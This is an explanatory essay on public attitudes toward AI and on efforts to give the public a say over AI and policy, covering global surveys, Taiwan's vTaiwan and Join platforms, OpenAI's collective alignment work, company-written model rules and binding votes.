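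The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants in the Global Dialogues trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than AI chatbots. This is some evidence that people would accept scientists as judges of whether a system is safe. It is weaker evidence that they want scientists to choose what AI should be for, since someone can trust her doctor's diagnosis without wanting the doctor to set health policy. Pew's questions about trust left out the public itself, for instance in a citizens' assembly, so they cannot show how many people would prefer to decide together.

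### Handing decisions to AI

The Global Dialogues found that 55 percent of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted AI companies. Yet a company can quickly change how its chatbot behaves, so anyone who relies on the chatbot also relies on the company.

Some participants would go further and let AI make political decisions, but it is unclear how many. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *Democracy and AI* reports 58 percent for almost the same statement about local elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* also gives 58 percent as the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives, while Banks's article gives it as the share who trust their chatbots, compared with 30 percent who trust their representatives. These are different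 claims, and it seems likely that one number has become attached to several of them. Until the organisation explains the difference, the 58 percent figure is not a sound basis for claiming that most of humanity would rather have AI in government.

Even the lower figure of 37 percent is high, but people can think that AI *could* decide better without wanting it to decide. A resident of the Provider's town might admit that the machine chooses better sites for bridges and still want a vote. *Democracy and AI* reports that 28 percent of participants said yes when asked more directly whether AI should overrule existing rules or authorities if it expects a better outcome. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants in the sixth round were also cautious about letting AI act independently for them.

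Americans seem more doubtful. In a YouGov (2026) survey, only 23 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 47 percent trusted it that much to provide accurate information. Most of those who trust AI to be accurate would apparently not let it settle moral questions. This supports the argument that people want some control as well as good results, but the 23 percent are a large minority, and their wishes are also part of humanity's will.

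### From a survey answer to a will

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 to see how much their wording mattered. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent of people chose, while 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent chose harm and 34 percent good. Every survey found more negative views than positive ones, so the direction is reliable, but the share of people with a positive view depended heavily on the question.

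All five surveys recruited people at random. Polls that anyone can join online can be very inaccurate. Roser cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Comparing countries is harder still, because people in different places may mean different things by "AI". Before Gallup began its 2026 poll of more than 140 countries, interviewers tested the questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition only confused people, so Gallup now names familiar tools, with different examples in each country. This makes the question clearer,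 but it also means that people in different countries are answering slightly different questions.

Participants also resisted having to choose between hope and worry. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore replaced the choice with separate questions about each feeling.

Many people surveyed about AI know little about it. In the worldwide study *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI. In the median country of Pew's 2025 survey, 14 percent had heard nothing about it. Gallup does not ask such people its questions about attitudes, so its results leave out their views, although AI may affect them as much as anyone. Lau and Nugroho found that many people who had never used AI still gave thoughtful answers, but those answers might change after a weekend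 of discussion, as opinions did at America in One Room.

Konya and colleagues count a preference as a will only if it is strong enough to move someone to act, so even a stable, informed answer may not qualify. Of the 27 percent of American voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI was likely to cause human extinction, nearly all left it off their list of the two most important issues. Jain's title attributes this to indifference. Some may instead have given a quick answer they did not really believe, and others may have thought that nothing they did would help. The poll results don't distinguish either group from people who don't care. Those who felt unable to help might act if they saw a way to, and their preference would then count as part of humanity's will.

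Answering a survey also usually changes nothing, and respondents know it. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to reduce this problem by recruiting "committed audiences", companies and governments that promise to take the results into account. But that promise gives each of a thousand respondents little idea of what their answers could achieve, whereas someone who votes on a data centre in her town knows what will happen if her side wins.

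## Attempts to make powerful systems answer to the public

An accurate record of what people want changes nothing unless someone with power acts on it. Konya and colleagues propose three mandates that cover both the record and its use.

For the first mandate, an international organisation would keep a free public record of humanity's will that nearly everyone on Earth could trust. It would question people continuously, and teams in each country would find participants, including people without internet access. Anyone could download the votes and inspect the model that infers the missing ones. Outsiders could also see participants' approximate locations, to check that the sample matched the geographic distribution of the world's population. An endowment would pay for everything, so no donor could threaten to withdraw funding.

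These precautions would work better against fraud than against subtle bias. A map of participants would show whether the organisation had reached northern Chad, but not whether it had spoken only to men there.

The second mandate is to get governments, companies and international bodies to use the record. Konya and colleagues propose showing politicians that listening to the public wins votes, and showing executives that it sells products. They admit that this may fail with governments that operate "more like mafias than democracies", where officials have the least reason to care what people want.

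The third mandate is to make the most powerful AI systems follow humanity's will, and Konya and colleagues suggest four ways to do it.

### Four ways to bind AI to humanity's will

One proposal is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a business for the harm it does to other people. The tax on an AI system would be *T* = *RM*, where *R* is the system's revenue and *M* is its misalignment, which ranges from 0 if it follows humanity's will perfectly to 1 if it is completely misaligned. A system with revenue of $10 billion and a misalignment of 0.2 would owe $2 billion.

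A company could still profit from making its system worse. If making the system more addictive raised revenue to $12 billion and misalignment to 0.3, the company would keep $8.4 billion after tax instead of $8 billion. Konya and colleagues suggest that the tax could rise more steeply as misalignment increases, which would weaken this incentive. But a developer who gives a model away has no revenue to tax, however much damage the model does.

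Konya and colleagues do not say who would calculate *M*. They warn that companies and governments might misrepresent humanity's will, and they list trustworthy verification as an unsolved problem. Whoever calculated *M* would have to predict a system's effects and choose an aggregation rule. In the town with three residents, averaging favoured the solar plant and a majority vote favoured the coal plant, so an AI that recommended solar would be aligned under one rule and misaligned under the other. Changing the rule could cost one company billions of dollars and save its rival as much, giving both a strong reason to lobby.

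A licensing requirement would make it illegal to release an AGI whose alignment fell below some threshold, with penalties as severe as prison. It would depend on the same disputed measurement of alignment. It could also protect large companies from competition, since a start-up would have to meet the same requirements. Neither a tax nor a licence would stop a government from building a misaligned AI for itself.

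National laws also don't bind other countries. Konya and colleagues therefore propose a worldwide deliberation, supported by a body such as the United Nations, to write rules so legitimate that every country competing to build powerful AI would adopt them. Winning that agreement through legitimacy would be hard, because the country in the lead would give up the most.

The remaining option is to win the race to AGI with a system that follows humanity's will more closely as it becomes more capable. Konya and colleagues call this the only way to guarantee that an aligned system wins, because some governments and open-source developers may escape taxes and licences. But the guarantee holds only if the alignment method works, and theirs is still a conjecture.

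Winning would also give a few people the power they were supposed to share. The builders would choose how to measure and aggregate humanity's will, and if their system were the most powerful in the world, nobody else could correct their mistakes or make them keep their promise.

### How Taiwan consulted the public about Uber

Real attempts to give the public a say have been much more modest. The most famous is vTaiwan, a consultation platform that volunteers from the Taiwanese civic technology group g0v built in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) traces it to the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied government buildings over a trade agreement with China. Afterwards, the government invited some of the activists to create a better way for it to communicate with young people.

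In 2015 vTaiwan considered how to regulate Uber, the ride-hailing company, which taxi drivers fiercely opposed. Participants wrote short comments on Polis and voted on one another's. *Sorting a Public?*, by Moats and Tseng, reports 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* gives more than 4,500 participants and 145 comments, so even the size of this much-studied consultation is uncertain.

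The votes soon revealed a group in favour of Uber and another, about twice as large, against it. According to MIT Technology Review, members of both groups then tried to win more support by writing comments that the other side could accept, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven comments won almost universal approval, including calls for fair regulation, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to work with several fleets. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, took the suggestions into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts.

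Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that the government agreed in May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus. Under the new rules, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and "high-end" services could take bookings through an app if they did not undercut existing taxis.

The consultation influenced the rules but didn't end the conflict. In early 2017 the government raised the maximum fine to Tw$25 million, or about $804,000, and Uber suspended its service, according to *Taiwan Uber drivers protest fine hike as app halts service* (2017). By then Uber's fines had passed $10 million, as Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017) reports. Uber later returned in partnership with car rental companies. In 2019 the government blocked this arrangement with a rule that Taiwan News says was nicknamed the "Uber Clause". The rule required rental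 customers to pay by the hour or the day, which made short rides impractical, according to Taipei Times (2019). Uber agreed to work with the taxi industry.

This is arguably close to what the participants wanted, since they had agreed that Uber should operate under fair rules. But four years of fines and new regulations may have done more to bring it about than the seven comments did.

Moats and Tseng also question whether the participants ever formed two camps. Polis's map of the votes shows one broad spectrum, which the software then divided into groups. The comments contained more varied positions than "for" and "against", and moderators could reword or remove them. The story of two hostile sides finding common ground may therefore partly reflect how the software grouped the participants.

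### When governments can ignore the answer

Officials, merchants and groups worried about children in Taiwan had been arguing about online alcohol sales without result. In March 2016 about 450 people took up the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they agreed that only a few companies should sell alcohol online, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put the recommendations into a draft bill by late April. But a new president took office in May, and her government withdrew every bill awaiting approval. According to MIT Technology Review, the alcohol bill never became law.

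According to High Impact Community Building's *vTaiwan public participation methods* (2016), the government agreed to act on each point of consensus or respond to it. By 2018 it was clear that no law required it to do so. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth". In *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, Tang acknowledges that the government doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but says that they often lead to action.

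They seem to have done so less often over time. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Beth Noveck quotes Hsu as saying that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators didn't take it seriously. Noveck directed the Governance Lab at New York University, which studies such projects, and had long feared this outcome.

Taiwan's government makes a firmer promise on its own petition site, Join. If a proposal gets 5,000 supporters, the responsible agencies have to discuss it and give a reasoned reply. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, about 2 percent of the proposals made by June 2022 (289 of 13,853) had reached that number. In one, a group of businesswomen asked the government to lift its restrictions on menstrual cups. They got 6,100 supporters within two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

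Officials could have refused, but they would have had to explain why in public. Join also lets people raise their own subjects, whereas on vTaiwan the government could decline to discuss an issue.

Taiwan later applied similar methods to AI. In 2023 its digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project launched "Alignment Assemblies" to learn which risks from AI worried people most, according to Democracy Technologies. In March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). That July the legislature passed a law against fraud that placed new duties on online advertising platforms. The assembly may have helped, but fraud was already a major political issue, so Taiwan might have passed a similar law anyway.

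Libya shows how little a consultation can do when the people with power do not want its result. In 2020 and 2021, UN mediators used the online platform Remesh to question hundreds of Libyans at a time, while 75 delegates negotiated a way out of the civil war. The participants could inform the talks, but only the delegates could vote. The delegates chose an interim government and planned national elections for December 2021, but the elections did not take place that month because rival politicians could not agree on the rules or on who could stand.

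### OpenAI asks the public

Companies have less obligation than governments to consult the public, but some have tried. OpenAI gave "democratic inputs" grants to ten teams with members from twelve countries, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what they learned. Public opinion sometimes changed from one day to the next, and people recruited online tended to be unusually optimistic about AI. Konya's team found that every session included a few people who strongly objected to any limit on which questions an AI assistant could answer, and that majority voting overruled them each time.

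Critics thought OpenAI had misunderstood democracy. Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* argues that the company wanted "a thin patina of legitimacy", since the public would not make any authoritative decisions. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* compares the programme to market research. OpenAI never hid that the results would not be binding, but the critics were right that it kept the power to decide.

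OpenAI's next steps are a better test of whether public input mattered. The company set up a team to collect public views and use them in the Model Spec, a published document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes made to the document that February.

A larger effort followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Where the people and the model disagreed, researchers or another AI model proposed changes to the Spec.

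People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it may seem, because the participants had never read the document. As OpenAI points out, the model used as a proxy for the Spec had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and would have appeared even with different rules.

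Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change about political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups, although participants supported both.

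OpenAI had a reasonable argument about the political content. A participant who reads one persuasive message has no reason to think about what would happen if someone sent a million of them, each written for a different voter. This is a weakness of asking people about single answers, and a longer discussion might have led participants to OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI did not go back to ask them, or to check that the changes it did adopt were what they had meant.

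The public input did more than make the process look legitimate, but it had an effect only where OpenAI agreed. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

Meta has consulted more people under similar terms, with participants giving their considered opinions and the company deciding what to do with them. Its first large "community forum", in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A second, in 2023, was about chatbots. Researchers at Stanford University helped run both as deliberative polls.

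### How companies write the rules for their models

The companies that build leading AI models still write most of the rules for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that dozens of employees have written parts of the Spec, any employee can suggest a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Outsiders can read, copy and comment on the document, and OpenAI says their feedback has led to many changes.

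The Model Spec arranges instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Default settings, which developers or users can change, rank below these. For example, a user can ask the model to insult them for fun, but neither users nor developers can override the rule against helping to make a bomb.

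OpenAI's approach is very different from what Konya and colleagues propose. OpenAI writes that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It fears that if it trained models to disobey instructions whenever they thought society would benefit, the company would be judging morality for everyone. The result is mostly direct alignment, with limits the company sets. For example, a user who wants help starting a tobacco company should get a business plan without a lecture on ethics, even though most of humanity might prefer fewer cigarettes.

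OpenAI's caution is sensible, given how hard it is to know what humanity wants. But the company can't avoid making moral judgments by having its models follow instructions, because it still decides which instructions they should refuse. It also weighs other interests, such as maintaining "OpenAI's license to operate", which is one of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec.

Anthropic likewise writes the constitution for its Claude models itself. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former employee of a cryptocurrency organisation, calls the January 2026 version the most thoughtful public document on AI values from any major company, but objects that Anthropic could rewrite it tomorrow because no amendment procedure involves anyone outside the company. An earlier Anthropic experiment showed that a company could train a model on principles written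 by the public, but it did not give the public any lasting say.

Publishing the rules is useful even if the public has no say in them. Journalists can compare what a model does with what its developer promised, and customers can switch to another developer. But the word "constitution" suggests a stronger check than this. A national constitution limits the government because officials cannot change it alone and courts can enforce it against them, whereas a company's constitution limits its models but not the company itself.

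### Parties, referendums and binding votes

Some people have tried to get public input into a legislature by winning seats there. Takahiro Anno, an engineer and novelist, founded the Japanese party Team Mirai in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes how the party collects proposals from citizens. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the draft only after the citizen confirms that it is accurate. If enough other people support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's legislators may introduce as a bill.

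The party won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7 percent of the vote. Its supporters can now vote it out if it stops listening, a power that vTaiwan's participants lacked. But eleven members cannot pass a law on their own in a chamber of 465, and many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one that would extend vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, to men.

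Team Mirai takes no position on divisive issues. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This is an honest way to handle disagreement, but like any high threshold, it favours existing law.

Ireland combined advice from citizens with a binding vote. In 2016 it began a citizens' assembly of ninety-nine randomly chosen people, who heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the law. The assembly could only advise, but Parliament then called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The essay on AI's two problems credits the assembly with a decision that five million people accepted, but the voters made that decision. Even people who had never heard of the assembly could vote against its recommendation, which gave the losing side a much better reason to accept the result than any report could have.

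The fairness of a binding vote depends on the rules about who can cast it. The same essay describes Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency organisation whose members vote with digital tokens. A change to its constitution takes at least 37 days and needs the participation of 4.5 percent of the voting tokens. No leader can quietly rewrite the rules, so Arbitrum's public is much better protected from its leaders than OpenAI's is. It is much worse protected from its richest members, because people with more tokens have more votes. According to the essay, one grant passed because its supporters held enough tokens. Only about 10 percent took part in votes.

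Revel and Pénigaud would keep the output of AI-assisted consultations advisory, because nobody can be sure that a tool has found the people's will. The Irish case suggests a way to respect that concern and still give the public real power. A consultation can help choose and improve a proposal, which the public then accepts or rejects in an ordinary vote that anyone can recount. This would be far too slow for every rule in a document like the Model Spec, but it might suit a few basic questions, such as whether a company may train its models to obey a government in secret.

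### Which cases people hear about

According to vTaiwan's website, 80 percent of its 26 cases, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action" by August 2018. That phrase could cover anything from a new law to a bill that died in parliament, like the one on alcohol. The figure also doesn't account for what the government would have done anyway.

Noveck (2021) repeated the figure in testimony to the US Congress, saying that over 80 percent of vTaiwan's deliberations had led to decisive action "because the process is designed to foster consensus". But the government chose which subjects to discuss. MIT Technology Review reports that the government used vTaiwan only for digital matters and kept it away from pension and labour reform, where people had more to lose. The success rate therefore does not show how well vTaiwan would work on the subjects officials avoided.

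The essay on AI's two problems says that Taiwan's use of Polis had twelve million participants and produced results that the government "uses directly". MIT Technology Review had counted about 200,000 people in vTaiwan's discussions. The larger number may include everyone who has used the Join platform, most of whom never helped to write a law.

Other places have had much less success. Madrid's consultation site, Decide Madrid, attracted almost half a million people. Noveck reports that residents had submitted 28,000 proposals since 2015 and that only one became policy. Expectations for such a site would be far too high if based only on the Uber case, and probably too low if based only on Madrid.

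To find out how much these methods change, researchers would have to follow every consultation from the start, including the ones that officials later dropped. They would also have to record what officials planned beforehand, because a consultation that made a minister give up a plan she liked would be much stronger evidence of public power than one that supported her plan.

The people who build these tools have doubts about them. In July 2026, about fifty researchers, developers and democracy practitioners met in Seoul to discuss AI and democracy, then voted on 33 statements using Polis. They agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives.
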